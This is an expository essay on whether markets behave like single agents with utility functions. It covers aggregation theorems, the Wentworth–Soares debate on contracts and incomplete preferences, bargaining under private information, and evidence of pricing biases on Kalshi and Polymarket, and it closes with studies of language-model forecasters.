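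These problems can persist even when people are very similar. Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch showed in 1986 that a market can follow any pattern Debreu's result allows when everyone has the same tastes and almost the same income. This is consistent with Gorman's condition, under which some groups of people with identical tastes behave as one. Gorman also required spending to rise in a straight line with income, which textbook tastes do not guarantee.

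These results show what could happen, but not how often it does. Kirman also describes work suggesting that large differences between people can make a market more regular. Werner Hildenbrand found that if each higher income class contains a smaller share of people than the one below, demand for each good falls as its price rises and there is only one equilibrium. Kirman considers this pattern of incomes unrealistic, but Hildenbrand later argued on other grounds that demand for a good should generally fall as its price rises. Jean-Michel Grandmont obtained a similar result for markets where people's tastes are spread widely enough. An observer should therefore not assume that a market with many different traders is harder to predict than one with a few similar ones.

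### What a representative agent can get wrong

Kirman's other objections apply even when a representative agent's choices match the market's. They may stop matching as soon as something changes. He cites a study by Paul Kupiec and Steven Sharpe of margin requirements, which set how much of their own money people must put up when they borrow to buy shares. A new requirement affects only some traders. One representative agent can match the market before the change and a different one can match it after, so using the first to predict the effect of the change gives misleading answers. An observer who had learned how prices responded to news under the old requirement could make the same mistake.

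The representative agent may also prefer a situation that the people it represents consider worse. Kirman describes an example by Michael Jerison in which two people always receive fixed shares of total income. A representative agent makes the same choices as the pair, but it prefers one combination of prices and incomes when both people prefer another. This is a problem for anyone who uses prices to judge a policy, as Feldman and colleagues proposed, if they treat the market as one household with preferences.

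Fitting a model of a single person to a market's history can also suggest a memory or a way of reasoning that nobody in the market has. Kirman cites Marco Lippi's work on the United Kingdom, where total consumption seemed to respond to incomes from many earlier periods. A representative consumer who makes very elaborate plans could explain this pattern. Lippi showed that it can also arise from many different people who each respond only to their present income or to last period's.

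Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, use a stricter definition. They ask whether the average of people's utilities, with a fixed weight for each person, can equal the utility that one representative gets from the average allocation. They also require the representative's utility function to be of the same general type as everyone else's. They prove that this is possible only if each person's utility has the form

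c × x + h,

where x is what the person receives, c is the same for everyone, and h is a constant that may differ between people. An extra pepper must then add as much to the utility of someone who has thousands as to that of someone who has none.

Logarithmic utility fails this test even if everyone is identical. If two people have 10 peppers each, their average utility, using logarithms to base 10, is 1. If one has 19 and the other has 1, the average is still 10 peppers, but average utility falls to about 0.64. A representative agent whose utility depends only on the average number of peppers cannot match both values. Yet two people with identical logarithmic tastes do satisfy Gorman's condition, because how money is divided between them does not affect what they buy in total. Whether a market "has a representative agent" therefore depends on whether the aim is to predict its purchases or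 to measure how well off its members are.

Jackson and Yariv also consider people who all share one reward. Suppose the group gives equal weight to two members with constant coefficients of risk aversion of 0.2 and 0.8. Their formula gives the group a coefficient of 0.5 when the reward is 1 unit, 0.32 when it is 10 and 0.24 when it is 100. A market's risk aversion could likewise change with traders' wealth, even if no individual's attitude to risk changed. An observer who estimated it when traders were poor could then remove the wrong risk premium from a price when they are rich.

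Wentworth wrote that a market does not, in general, have a utility function, and that economists call this the nonexistence of a representative agent. None of these results is quite that claim. One commenter, who had searched the economics literature with the AI safety researcher Ryan Kidd, replied that nobody seemed to have proved it formally. They had found a paper showing that a market's utility function could not take one restricted form, but nothing general enough, and a cash bounty had not produced a proof either. They thought that Gorman's result and Jackson and Yariv's both assume too much about the form a market's utility function must take. The commenter considered Wentworth's claim original and not too difficult to show informally. The example in which either Alice or Bob gets the gain from a trade proves it informally for one small market, but does not establish which other markets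 behave the same way.

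## The reply that able traders would remove the hidden dependence

Soares thought the market of Alice and Bob looked inconsistent only because Wentworth had described its choices by the total number of peppers and mushrooms. Alice and Bob each care only about their own goods, so a description of an outcome should list who receives what. A trade in which Alice gives up mushrooms for peppers then has a different outcome from one in which Bob does, and the market can consistently accept one and refuse the other.

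This deals with the path dependence after the 100,000-pepper sale, when the market's next response depended on whether Alice or Bob had received the gain. The two histories lead to different divisions, so a scoring of divisions can fit both responses. But an outside observer who sees only prices and totals still cannot see the division, whether it counts as part of the outcome or as part of the market's hidden state.

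### Gains that a veto leaves behind

Wentworth answered that the market would still refuse certain gains. Suppose an outsider makes two offers. In one, Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms. In the other, Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, although accepting both would leave Alice with 2 more peppers and Bob with the same number of mushrooms as before.

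Soares flatly denied that able traders would do this. They would accept both offers, Alice would give Bob one of the 2 spare peppers, and each would be a pepper better off. Wentworth noted that the arrangement requires side deals at prices other than the market price. Soares agreed, and expected traders to fight for such deals because they want the peppers.

Alice and Bob can often do better than split 2 peppers. If a mushroom is worth x peppers to both of them, the first offer is worth 2x − 1 peppers to the pair and the second is worth 3 − 2x. The two values always add up to 2, so at least one of the offers is worth taking. At 3 peppers per mushroom, the first offer is worth 5 peppers and the second would leave them 3 peppers worse off. Bob should therefore give Alice peppers in return for agreeing to the first, and they should refuse the second. An observer who knew the price could predict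 both answers without knowing who owned what.

Side payments help less with large offers. Alice and Bob could already compensate each other when they refused 64,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms, the offer Carol accepted. To behave like Carol, they would have to agree on a policy before they knew which offer was coming.

### Agreeing before the offers arrive

Soares gives an example of such a policy. Alice and Bob know that they will receive one of two equally likely offers. Either Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or the reverse. They cannot trade with each other. If they decide only when the offer arrives, the one who would lose a dollar vetoes it. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each has an expected gain of $499,999.50.

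The same idea works for the offer that only Carol accepted. Suppose that offer and its mirror image, in which the outsider gives 21,333 mushrooms for 30,000 peppers, are equally likely. Neither offer alone brings in enough for the winner to compensate the loser. But Alice and Bob could promise to accept whichever one comes and then divide everything so that each has half the wealth. Alice would gain more from the first offer than she would lose from the second, and Bob would gain more from the second than he would lose from the first. If they judge gambles by average utility, the promise is worth as much to each of them as having about 1.7% more of both goods.

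If they extended the promise to every offer that Carol would accept, the two markets would respond identically, and an observer would no longer need to know which was which. But Bob would not sign if he expected only offers for mushrooms, and he would want to back out once a mushroom offer arrived, so the promise needs an enforceable contract. Soares thought that sufficiently capable agents would keep such agreements even without enforcement. Wentworth said it was a theorem that groups of agents are not themselves agents. Soares replied that the theorem might hold for the agents in economics textbooks, whose decision theories he considered broken.

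Alice and Bob must also agree on how to share a gain. Adding up their utilities does not settle this, because doubling all of Alice's scores would describe the same preferences but give her twice the influence. Soares thought one would need to know what each of them considers fair, and suggested that there may be standard answers, such as giving each person a utility halfway between their best and worst deals. If Alice and Bob had shared the gain from the 100,000-pepper sale roughly this way, a mushroom would have ended up worth about 19.2 peppers, instead of 17.9 or 20.6. An observer would need to know their sharing rule, as well as their tastes and holdings, to predict that figure.

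A consistent trader can also fail to take a certain gain. Carol has a utility function, yet she would refuse to sell 10,000 mushrooms for 59,000 peppers and would also refuse to buy 10,000 mushrooms for 58,000, though doing both would earn her 1,000 peppers. She would accept the pair if she knew both offers were coming, so it is fair to expect a system to take certain gains only when it can foresee the offers.

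### A contract not to veto

Wentworth came round to much of this. Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, write that Soares had convinced Wentworth his earlier argument was wrong, because it allowed traders to exchange goods but not to sign contracts. They illustrate the new argument with a pizza that the two of them share, and give each topping a score:

| Topping | Wentworth | Lorell |
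|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Wentworth and Lorell receive several random offers to replace their current pizza with another, and accept only if both prefer the new one. Wentworth vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni, but both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. If "no preference" meant an equal score, all three pizzas would have to score the same, which contradicts that shared preference.

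Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete when they include three options like these, where the system prefers one to another and will not rank the third against either. The earlier example with only two pizza toppings meets this definition once someone offers a penny, because the friends prefer pepperoni and a penny to pepperoni alone but will not trade either for mushroom.

The two can gain by signing a contract before any offers arrive. Wentworth gives up his veto on changes from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell gives up his on changes from anchovy to pepperoni. But one kind of change may happen more often than the other. If the contract led to much less anchovy, for example, Lorell might regret signing it. So when they sign, they let chance decide whether each of them loses his veto. Raising the probability that Wentworth loses his makes anchovy more common, and raising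 the probability that Lorell loses his makes it less common, so some pair of probabilities leaves it exactly as common as before.

Suppose they start with cheese and receive three offers, each equally likely to be any of the five toppings. If both gave up their vetoes for certain, the chance of ending with anchovy would fall from 16.8% to 15.2%. It stays at 16.8% if Wentworth gives up his veto for certain and Lorell gives up his with probability 7/9:

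| Final pizza | With both vetoes | With the randomised contract |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Pepperoni | 23.2% | 28.0% |
| Anchovy | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Sausage | 48.8% | 48.8% |

The contract's only effect is to replace some mushroom with pepperoni, which both of them want, so both gain however strongly they feel about anchovy.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that strongly incomplete preferences always leave room for a contract like this. Preferences that are not strongly incomplete can be written as a utility function that gives the same score to options the system will not rank against each other. A group that keeps signing beneficial contracts should therefore end up with a utility function, unless its members fail to agree on how to share the gains.

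They present this as an intuitive argument rather than a rigorous proof, and list several problems with it. The two friends plan ahead when they sign the contract but, oddly, consider only the next pizza when they trade. If they planned ahead throughout, they might accept mushroom in the hope of meeting a vegetarian who would swap it for sausage. The value of mushroom would then fall as time ran out, or if they learned that few vegetarians were around. The contract would have to be a policy that responds to such changes instead of a fixed ranking.

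The friends may also disagree about which offers are coming. If Lorell expected many chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni and few to swap mushroom for anchovy, he would think a probability of 7/9 too high, and there might be no figure both would accept. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might repair the argument then. The problem is serious for financial markets, where disagreement is a large part of why people trade.

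### What a complete market already does

*Why Not Subagents?* has an alternative title for economists, "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences". Traders in a complete market don't have to invent the side deals that Soares had in mind, because the contracts they need are already on sale. Bueren's lecture slides, *Equilibrium with Complete Markets*, show why competition there leaves no trade that would benefit someone and harm nobody. Anything a person would rather have must cost more than they can afford, so giving it to them would mean taking something from somebody else.

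Bueren's slides then find all such allocations by imagining a planner who divides the total stock of goods to maximise

a₁ × u₁ + a₂ × u₂ + … + aₙ × uₙ,

where each u is one person's utility and each a is that person's weight. A method named after the economist Takashi Negishi picks out the weights at which everyone can exactly afford what the planner gives them. The planner's best achievable score for each total stock then serves as the utility function of a representative agent. According to *Lecture 05 GE, Efficiency, Aggregation*, slides from a Princeton course on asset pricing, assets in a complete market have the same prices as they would in an economy with a single agent.

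Constructing this representative agent does not require Gorman's straight-line condition. *Intertemporal Asset Pricing with Heterogeneous Consumers and without Demand Aggregation* (Constantinides, 1982) is a standard reference for the result. The drawback is that the agent's preferences depend on the weights, which depend on who is rich.

For Alice and Bob, if a is Alice's weight, the price of a mushroom in peppers is

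((2 − a) ÷ (1 + a)) × (total peppers ÷ total mushrooms).

With their utilities on a common scale, a is also Alice's share of the wealth. At the start, a is 1/2 and the ratio of peppers to mushrooms is 3, so the price is 3. After the 100,000-pepper sale, the ratio is 16, and Alice's weight is about 31% if Bob receives the whole gain and about 42% if she does. These weights give the two different prices found earlier. If they had agreed to keep their weights equal, the price would be 16 regardless of the history.

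### What an observer still has to know

In this small market, someone who knows the couple's tastes and the total stock can work out Alice's weight from the price. Outsiders can rarely do this for real traders, whose beliefs and tastes they do not know.

In the earlier markets X and Y, the traders have already placed all the bets they want, so they have missed no gains and a contract between them would add nothing. Yet an outsider cannot tell the two markets apart by their shared price of 60 cents. X's representative agent is certain that the probability is 60%, while Y's is unsure whether it is 90% or 30% and will revise its estimate after the next result. Soares's reply can therefore explain why a market of able traders would have a utility function, but an outsider cannot learn from it what that function is.

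Mukoyama notes in *Incomplete Market Models in Macroeconomics* that the distribution of wealth does not matter in a complete market under some utility functions, including one that macroeconomists often use. But economists who use that function usually assume that everyone has the same tastes.

An observer who correctly infers the representative agent from one set of prices may still be wrong about other prices. Leisen (2020) points out that the usual analysis fits an agent to prices over a fixed period, but the agent's form may depend on the period's length. Preferences inferred from one-month options might therefore not explain the prices of one-year options.

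Incomplete markets can leave gains uncaptured even without vetoes. According to the Princeton slides, when such a market runs over several periods, a planner could usually make people better off using only the contracts already on sale. These gains remain because each trader takes prices as given and ignores how their trades, together with everyone else's, shift wealth between people. Many traders would have to change their behaviour together to capture the gains.

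### Taking gains without ranking everything

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only one way of acting on incomplete preferences, refusing any change that a member dislikes. He proposed another, the Caprice Rule. A system following it compares whole sequences of trades and rules out any sequence if another would be at least as good by every member's scores and better by at least one member's. It chooses arbitrarily among the rest. If the friends have mushroom and know they can swap it for anchovy and then for pepperoni, the rule forbids them to stay with mushroom, so they get the benefit of the contract without signing one.

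Their preferences stay incomplete. A system following the rule might swap one option for another, swap back, and then decline a slightly better version of the option it had just given up. No set of scores would produce that behaviour, but the system has lost nothing by its own standards.

Wentworth replied that the rule requires the system to know which offers are coming, and the friends don't know that. Thornley answered that they could treat an uncertain future as a lottery and apply the rule to lotteries. They will choose a better lottery if they know it is available, and missing one they don't know about gives them no reason to change their preferences. He accepted that the original argument could still apply where someone who plans ahead sets the preferences of a system that does not. Even then, he argued, completing the preferences helps only if some missed opportunities are more likely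 than others, because the designer gains nothing by favouring an option that avoids one loss and causes another that is equally likely.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, supports Thornley with proofs for a similar rule. An agent following this rule never carries out a plan that is strictly worse than another it could have chosen. Petersen proves that, given what it knows, such an agent cannot be money-pumped and never passes up a certain gain, even under uncertainty. If the agent discovers options it had never considered, its earlier choices may force it to favour one of two options it cannot rank. But some choices remain arbitrary however many it faces.

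Wentworth objected that the rule only moves the problem to the beginning, because the agent picks a plan and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen compared the agent with a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this does not mean it preferred the hay all along, and next time it might choose the water.

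Whoever is right about the word "complete", an observer trying to predict a market needs to know which plan the system has picked, and a price may not show it. Petersen also treats a single agent with gaps in its preferences as different from a group of agents. The results therefore show that a system can take every certain gain without having a utility function, but not that traders with separate interests would agree on a rule for doing so.

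### Private information

So far, Alice and Bob have known each other's tastes. If they don't, each has a reason to exaggerate the compensation they need, and a deal that would benefit both may fail. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied this problem with one buyer and one seller of a single object. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only the range of values it might have for the other. Both care only about their average gains, and either can walk away. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that if the two ranges overlap and every value within them is possible, no bargaining procedure can ensure that the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does, unless an outsider pays a subsidy.

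In their example, both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 dollar. A subsidy would have to be at least a sixth of a dollar, which equals the average gain from perfect trading. Without it, the best procedure produces a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25 cents. One such procedure has the buyer and seller name prices at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, a seller who values the object at 40 cents asks for about 52, and a buyer who values it at 60 offers about 48. They don't trade, although a trade would have created a combined gain of 20 cents. About 44% of the worthwhile trades do not happen, but these are mostly the less valuable ones, so the loss is about 16% of the possible gains.

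Soares asked whether people as clever as himself, who badly wanted more goods, would find some way to get richer. The theorem assumes that both people bargain as well as possible, so greater cleverness does not remove the obstacle. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) still treats this obstacle as basic to negotiations over mergers, patents and labour contracts.

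The obstacle does not arise in every case. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then leads to trade exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two people can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough, or if their wealth has a large enough effect on what they will pay. An earlier draft of the paper adds that, in symmetric cases, the efficient procedure has to decide at random who gets the object when the two values are nearly equal. Alice and Bob value an extra pepper less the more peppers they have, so the 1983 theorem does not strictly cover them.

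Gresik and Satterthwaite found in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency* that the best trading procedures waste less as the number of traders grows. Private information is therefore a weaker objection to Soares in a busy market for a standard contract than in a side deal between two traders. But he relied on side deals to remove the dependence on hidden holdings.

### Markets that merely have no money pump

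By the end of the dialogue, Wentworth had conceded a good deal about very capable traders, but he maintained his claim about existing systems. The pancreas and the thalamus, for example, will not start making side trades of energy just because someone has shown that both could gain. Participants in today's best financial markets coordinate poorly, and might not keep unenforced agreements of the kind Soares described even if they knew about them. Soares accepted that many current systems are even worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding money pumps. He doubted that this mattered for the advanced AI systems he wanted to understand, while Wentworth expected to learn about such systems from bacteria and markets.

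One reader of the dialogue thought both of Soares's methods would struggle when the parties are far apart. For example, a villager in medieval France would have found it very hard to send the equivalent of 10 dollars to a villager in China, because many people would have had to pass the payment along, and it would have had to be worth the trouble to each of them.

Wentworth and Lorell later used the argument to challenge economists who say that real markets have no representative agent. If those economists are right, the members of those markets are missing contracts that would benefit all of them, and anyone who arranged one could charge a share of the gain. Wentworth and Lorell asked why the economists had not become rich this way. They expected most of the work to be designing contracts whose benefits ordinary people could see, and selling them. That work costs money, as does finding out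 what each party wants. If arranging a contract costs 100 dollars, gains of 50 dollars can go unclaimed indefinitely, and which offers the market accepts will still depend on who owns what.

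## Can an outsider predict the errors in prices?

The five positions give different answers. If prices summarise what traders know, as Hayek and Sumner hold, nobody with only public information should be able to identify which prices are too high after allowing for risk. Yudkowsky expects the same of busy markets where trading is cheap, but thinks errors can persist where correcting them is unprofitable. If a price is a weighted sum of beliefs, its errors may follow a pattern. For example, if traders behave as Manski assumes, likely events should happen more often than their prices imply, and unlikely ones less often. The question matters less to Wentworth and Soares's position, since Wentworth grants that prices may be efficient.

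To test these predictions, a researcher collects prices, waits for the outcomes and checks whether the errors average zero. The researcher then sorts the errors by something an observer could have known at the time, such as the price itself, the subject, the time left or the price on another exchange. If any of these predicts the average error, the price was not efficient relative to people who had that information.

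### Shares

This test requires a known outcome, but nobody learns what a share was really worth on a given day. Economists instead test whether they can predict returns. When they can, they cannot easily tell mispricing from the reward for risk that Fama's condition allows. Fama called this the joint-hypothesis problem, because any test of efficiency also tests a theory of the return investors require. If one group of shares returns 10% a year and the rest return 7%, traders may be underpricing the first group, or investors may require the extra 3 percentage points as compensation for its risk.

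A market that passes the test may still have large errors in its prices. Lawrence Summers showed this in *Does the Stock Market Rationally Reflect Fundamental Values?* (1986) with a model in which the logarithm of a share's price is the logarithm of its value plus an error. Each month, a fraction α of the old error remains and a new random error is added. Summers set α at 0.98, so half of an error disappears in about three years. He set the variance of the errors at 0.08, so prices are typically 28% away from value. He set the variance of the monthly changes in value at 0.001.

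Because errors fade, a high return this month should make a low one slightly more likely next month. In this model, the correlation between the two is

−(1 − α)² × 0.08 ÷ (2 × (1 − α) × 0.08 + 0.001),

or about −0.008. With 50 years of monthly returns, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.04 in either direction, five times as large. Summers calculated that researchers would need just over 5,000 years of data to have an even chance of detecting the inefficiency. Using longer periods helps less than one might hope. The correlation between one three-year return and the next would be about −0.18, but 50 years contain only 16 such periods, and chance then produces correlations of about 0.25.

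Traders would have the same difficulty. A trader who knew that a share was 28% too expensive could expect the error to shrink by about 0.6 percentage points in the next month, when the price typically moves by 6% or 7%. Summers argued that speculators who cannot identify such errors will not remove them. His model shows only that the usual tests would not detect errors this large, not that real shares are this badly priced. The economist Fischer Black, in *Noise* (1986), proposed calling a market efficient if its prices are between half and twice the true value, and guessed that almost all markets meet this standard at least 90% of the time.

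### What Kalshi's outcomes show

Researchers can measure the error in an event contract's price directly, because they learn the outcome. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, did this for 46,282 Kalshi contracts on 12,403 events between 2021 and April 2025. They left out contracts that had less than $1,000 of trading, had very wide spreads or lasted under 24 hours. For each of the rest, they recorded the last price before trading closed and the prices at 24-hour intervals before that, for up to ten days.

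They found that higher prices did go with more likely events, and that prices became more accurate each day as the close approached. To look for a remaining bias, they fitted the line

payoff − price = a + b × price

to the YES contracts. If prices were unbiased, a and b would both be zero. In cents, a was about −1.7 and b about 0.034. A contract at 10 cents therefore paid on average about 1.4 cents less than it cost, and one at 90 cents paid about 1.3 cents more. This is the favourite-longshot bias, and it appeared at every interval from ten days before the close to the last trade.

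An error of 1.4 cents matters little to someone reading a price as a probability, but a lot to someone buying cheap contracts. People who paid 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, after fees. Fees explain some of this loss, but mispricing explains most of it. Whelan shows in *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* that fees can produce a longshot bias in returns even when every price equals the true probability. Kalshi's fee, in dollars, was 0.07 × price × (1 − price), which is about 7% of the cost of a 5-cent contract and less than 0.4% of the cost of a 95-cent one.

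Kalshi's records also show who made each offer and who accepted it. Those who accepted lost 31% on the average contract, and those who made the offers lost 10%. Both groups lost most on cheap contracts, which is hard to explain by disagreement alone. In a model by Bürgi and colleagues, if traders' beliefs were scattered around the true probability, the people making offers would earn their best returns on cheap contracts. The model fits the data only if the average belief lies about 9% of the way from the truth to 50%, so that traders on average give an event with a 5% chance a probability of about 9%. The third position therefore seems incomplete, because weighting traders' beliefs does not remove an error that most of them share.

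### The size of the bias on Polymarket

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, examined a much larger sample, of 588 million trades on Polymarket between November 2022 and March 2026. They calculated what each purchase would have returned, before fees, if the buyer had held it until the outcome. The answer for cheap contracts depends on how one takes the average:

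| What counts equally | Return below 10 cents | Return at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| Each contract | −6.3% | +0.28% |
| Each dollar spent | −19.4% | +0.83% |
| Each group of related contracts | +4.1% | +0.39% |

A group is, for example, a presidential election with a separate contract for each candidate. Buyers of longshots tended to get worse returns in groups with many contracts and in groups where people spent a lot on longshots. Counting each group once gives these groups less weight, which turns the loss into a gain. The returns are also very uncertain, because a single winning contract bought at 2 cents pays 50 times its cost. The 95% confidence interval for the loss of 19.4% runs from a loss of 47% to a gain of 8%. The small gains on favourites are more certain, as all three intervals exclude zero.

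The errors are tiny when measured in probability. Across all purchases below 10 cents, contracts paid out 0.23 percentage points less often than their prices implied. With each contract weighted equally, they paid out 0.24 points more often. An observer who only wants a probability estimate can ignore errors this small.

Results for each subject are more informative than the overall average. Buyers of political longshots lost 16% when contracts were weighted equally and 46% when they were weighted by dollars, while buyers of political favourites gained between 1.0% and 1.4%. Longshots on cryptocurrency prices also lost money on both measures. Sports longshots made money on both, although neither result was statistically clear. Moshrefi mentions earlier studies that found the reverse of the usual bias in betting on American baseball and ice hockey. An observer who assumed that longshots are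 always overpriced would therefore be wrong in some markets.

Recent data give little support to the common belief, repeated in *Asterisk* magazine's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026), that more bettors make markets more accurate. On Kalshi, the bias was largest in the least-traded fifth of contracts, but among the rest it did not shrink as trading grew. On Polymarket, buyers of longshots lost 29% in the most heavily traded quarter of the sample and between 4% and 7% in the others.

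### Subject and time to settlement

Le measured how far prices are from outcomes by subject and by the time left before a contract closes. The method fits a number b that converts a price p into a corrected probability,

pᵇ ÷ (pᵇ + (1 − p)ᵇ),

leaving aside a second term that corrects for YES contracts being too expensive or too cheap in general. If b is 1, the price needs no correction. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50 cents, and if it is below 1, they are too extreme. For Kalshi's political contracts between two days and a week before the close, b was 1.83, so a price of 70 cents corresponded to a probability of about 83%.

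Politics also had the largest error on a simpler measure, the average gap between price and frequency. The gap was 11.7 percentage points for politics, 2.2 for entertainment, 1.6 for weather and finance, and less than 1 for sport and cryptocurrency. Sport prices needed little correction in the final week, but more than a month ahead they were much too close to 50 cents. Weather prices were too extreme in the final two days, perhaps because traders overreact to forecasts.

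Bürgi and colleagues, by contrast, found a weaker relation between price and error in politics than in most other subjects. The samples may explain the difference. Two-thirds of their prices were at most 10 cents or at least 90, while Le left out anything below 5 cents or above 95. Le also gave heavily traded contracts more weight, and political prices looked much better when each trade counted equally. In Kalshi's political markets, larger trades were made at less accurate prices, although Wolfers and Zitzewitz had suggested that giving more weight to wealthy traders might improve a forecast. The same pattern on Polymarket was too uncertain to rely on.

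The political result also rests on far fewer independent outcomes than trades. The millions of political trades on Kalshi that Le studied concern about 850 events, many of which were parts of the same election. Political prices on Polymarket were also too close to 50 cents, but traders there were betting on many of the same races, so their prices are only partly independent evidence. When Le allowed for such dependence, about half the variation in b across subjects, times and trade sizes was noise, but politics still differed from the other subjects.

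### Other prices as public information

An observer can also compare exchanges. Clinton and Huang, in *Prediction Markets? The Accuracy and Efficiency of $2.4 Billion in the 2024 Presidential Election*, studied more than 2,500 political markets over the last five weeks of the campaign. On the eve of the election, 93% of PredictIt's markets favored the correct outcome, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), much of this gap comes from differences in the questions, since Kalshi and especially Polymarket offered bets on matters such as the exact winning margin or whether a candidate would say a particular word. When question type is taken into account, Kalshi and Polymarket did about equally well, and PredictIt still did better.

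These percentages are a poor guide to whether prices were wrong. If every favourite on an exchange cost 67 cents and the prices were perfectly calibrated, 67% of the favourites would win. Clinton and Huang's evidence on price movements is more informative about efficiency. Prices for the same contract differed between exchanges, and in the national presidential markets a jump on one day was often followed by a move back. An observer who had just seen a jump could therefore expect part of it to reverse.

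When exchanges disagree, it helps to know which one usually moves first. Aktuğ and Torul (2026) compared nine betting platforms during the same election and attributed nearly 85% of price discovery to Polymarket and Betfair. Someone following a slower platform could have improved on its price by checking those two.

The wording of a contract can help predict the error in its price. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analysed 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that people bet too much on YES in markets that mostly end in NO. The professional traders who take the other side earn enough from this to cover what they lose to better-informed customers.

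Some people evidently predict pricing errors well enough to profit from them. The Jerusalem Post reported research on Polymarket in which 44% of the accounts that looked skilled in one set of events also looked skilled in another, compared with about 10% for actively managed mutual funds. Large past winnings were a much weaker sign of skill. Only 12% of the biggest winners beat a benchmark built from random simulations of their trading, and about 60% of the merely lucky winners lost money on the second set of events. Polymarket's prices are therefore inefficient relative to a small group, even if most people could not match that group's forecasts.

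### Whether the errors are worth trading on

A predictable error may still be too small to exploit. Bürgi and colleagues give the example of a Kalshi contract on inflation that cost 32 cents for YES and 72 for NO. Buying NO at 72 is equivalent to selling YES at 28, so the midpoint for YES is 30. Someone who buys YES at 32 pays 2 cents above the midpoint plus a fee of about 1.5 cents, so buying is profitable only if the midpoint is more than about 3.5 cents too low. Only $33.60 worth of contracts was available at 32 cents.

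The average errors on Kalshi were smaller than this. By the fitted line, a buyer at 90 cents can expect to gain 1.3 cents before the 0.6-cent fee. Paying 1 cent above the midpoint would use up the rest. People who made offers and waited for others to accept did better, earning 2.6% on contracts that cost 50 cents or more, at a time when Kalshi charged them no fee. But the return on a single contract had a standard deviation of 33%, so a trader would need roughly 640 unrelated contracts before the expected return was twice the standard deviation of the average return.

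An error can also persist because correcting it ties up money. Suppose an event a year away is 95% likely, savings accounts pay 4%, and the exchange pays no interest. A contract at 92 cents is underpriced by 3 cents, but its expected return is only 3.3%, so a buyer would do better to leave the money in the bank. Overpricing is easier to correct. If the contract cost 97 cents, NO would cost 3 cents and be worth 5 on average, which is a large return even over a year. Prices of distant favourites can therefore stay too low even when no trader is overlooking a profit. Bürgi and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Lionel Page and Robert Clemen, who explained a longshot bias on the exchange InTrade this way and found no significant bias close to the end of trading.

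Lost interest cannot explain all of the bias. For sports contracts more than a month from closing, Le's correction turns a price of 70 cents into a probability of about 81%. That is an expected gain of 11 cents on 70 within a few months, far more than a savings account pays. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also compared markets by how much money a seller had to commit. On some Polymarket events, a seller can use one dollar to back a YES contract on every candidate, since only one can win. Buyers of longshots lost 26% of their money in those events and 10% elsewhere, whereas their losses should have been smaller in those events if tied-up money kept the bias in place. The events differ in other ways, so this does not show that easier selling makes the bias worse. Longshots also lost money in markets without fees.

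The pricing error Le estimated for politics would be large enough to exploit if it persisted. A trader who bought at 70 cents and paid a 1.5-cent fee would expect to gain about 11 cents if the true probability were 83%. But Le estimated the correction from known outcomes, and it may not hold at the next election. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, found that favourites in daily temperature markets were too expensive in the last 12 hours, yet simple corrections to the prices did not improve the forecasts by a statistically significant amount.

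On Kalshi, b in the fitted line fell from 0.048 in 2024 to 0.021 in the first months of 2025, before Bürgi and colleagues' results were widely known. Publication may shrink the biases further. Whelan predicted in *Presentation on Prediction Markets and their Future* that both biases and fees will decline. Polymarket's data, which run to March 2026, still show a bias in politics and cryptocurrency.

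### Artificial forecasters

Observers now often have a forecast from a large language model, an AI system trained on text. Comparing this forecast with a price is fair only if both use information from the same time. A model asked about a past event may have learned the outcome in training or may find it by searching the web. But a price recorded just before the outcome reflects news too recent to be in an older model's training data. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) addresses this by comparing each model with the last price before that model's training data end. The study uses Manifold, where people bet with play money, so its results are not evidence about the markets discussed here.

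*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes Prophet Arena, a test in which models forecast events that are still open, so they can't look up the answer. It scores forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The leading models scored between 0.18 and 0.22, about the same as market prices, and were better calibrated. But all of them lost money when betting on their forecasts. GPT-5 did best, and most models got back less than 90 cents per dollar staked. A forecaster that is as accurate as the price overall can still lose money, because it bets only where it disagrees with the price, and its advantage on those bets must exceed the cost of trading.

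*AIA Forecaster* (2025) tests whether combining a model's forecast with the price improves accuracy, which is more useful to an observer who does not want to bet. On a set of questions from liquid markets, the price was more accurate than the AI system, but the best mixture of the two was more accurate than either alone. It gave the AI about a third of the weight, so a price of 60 cents and an AI forecast of 75% would combine to about 65%. The researchers chose the weight for each question using only the other questions, so the improvement does not come simply from fitting the answers.

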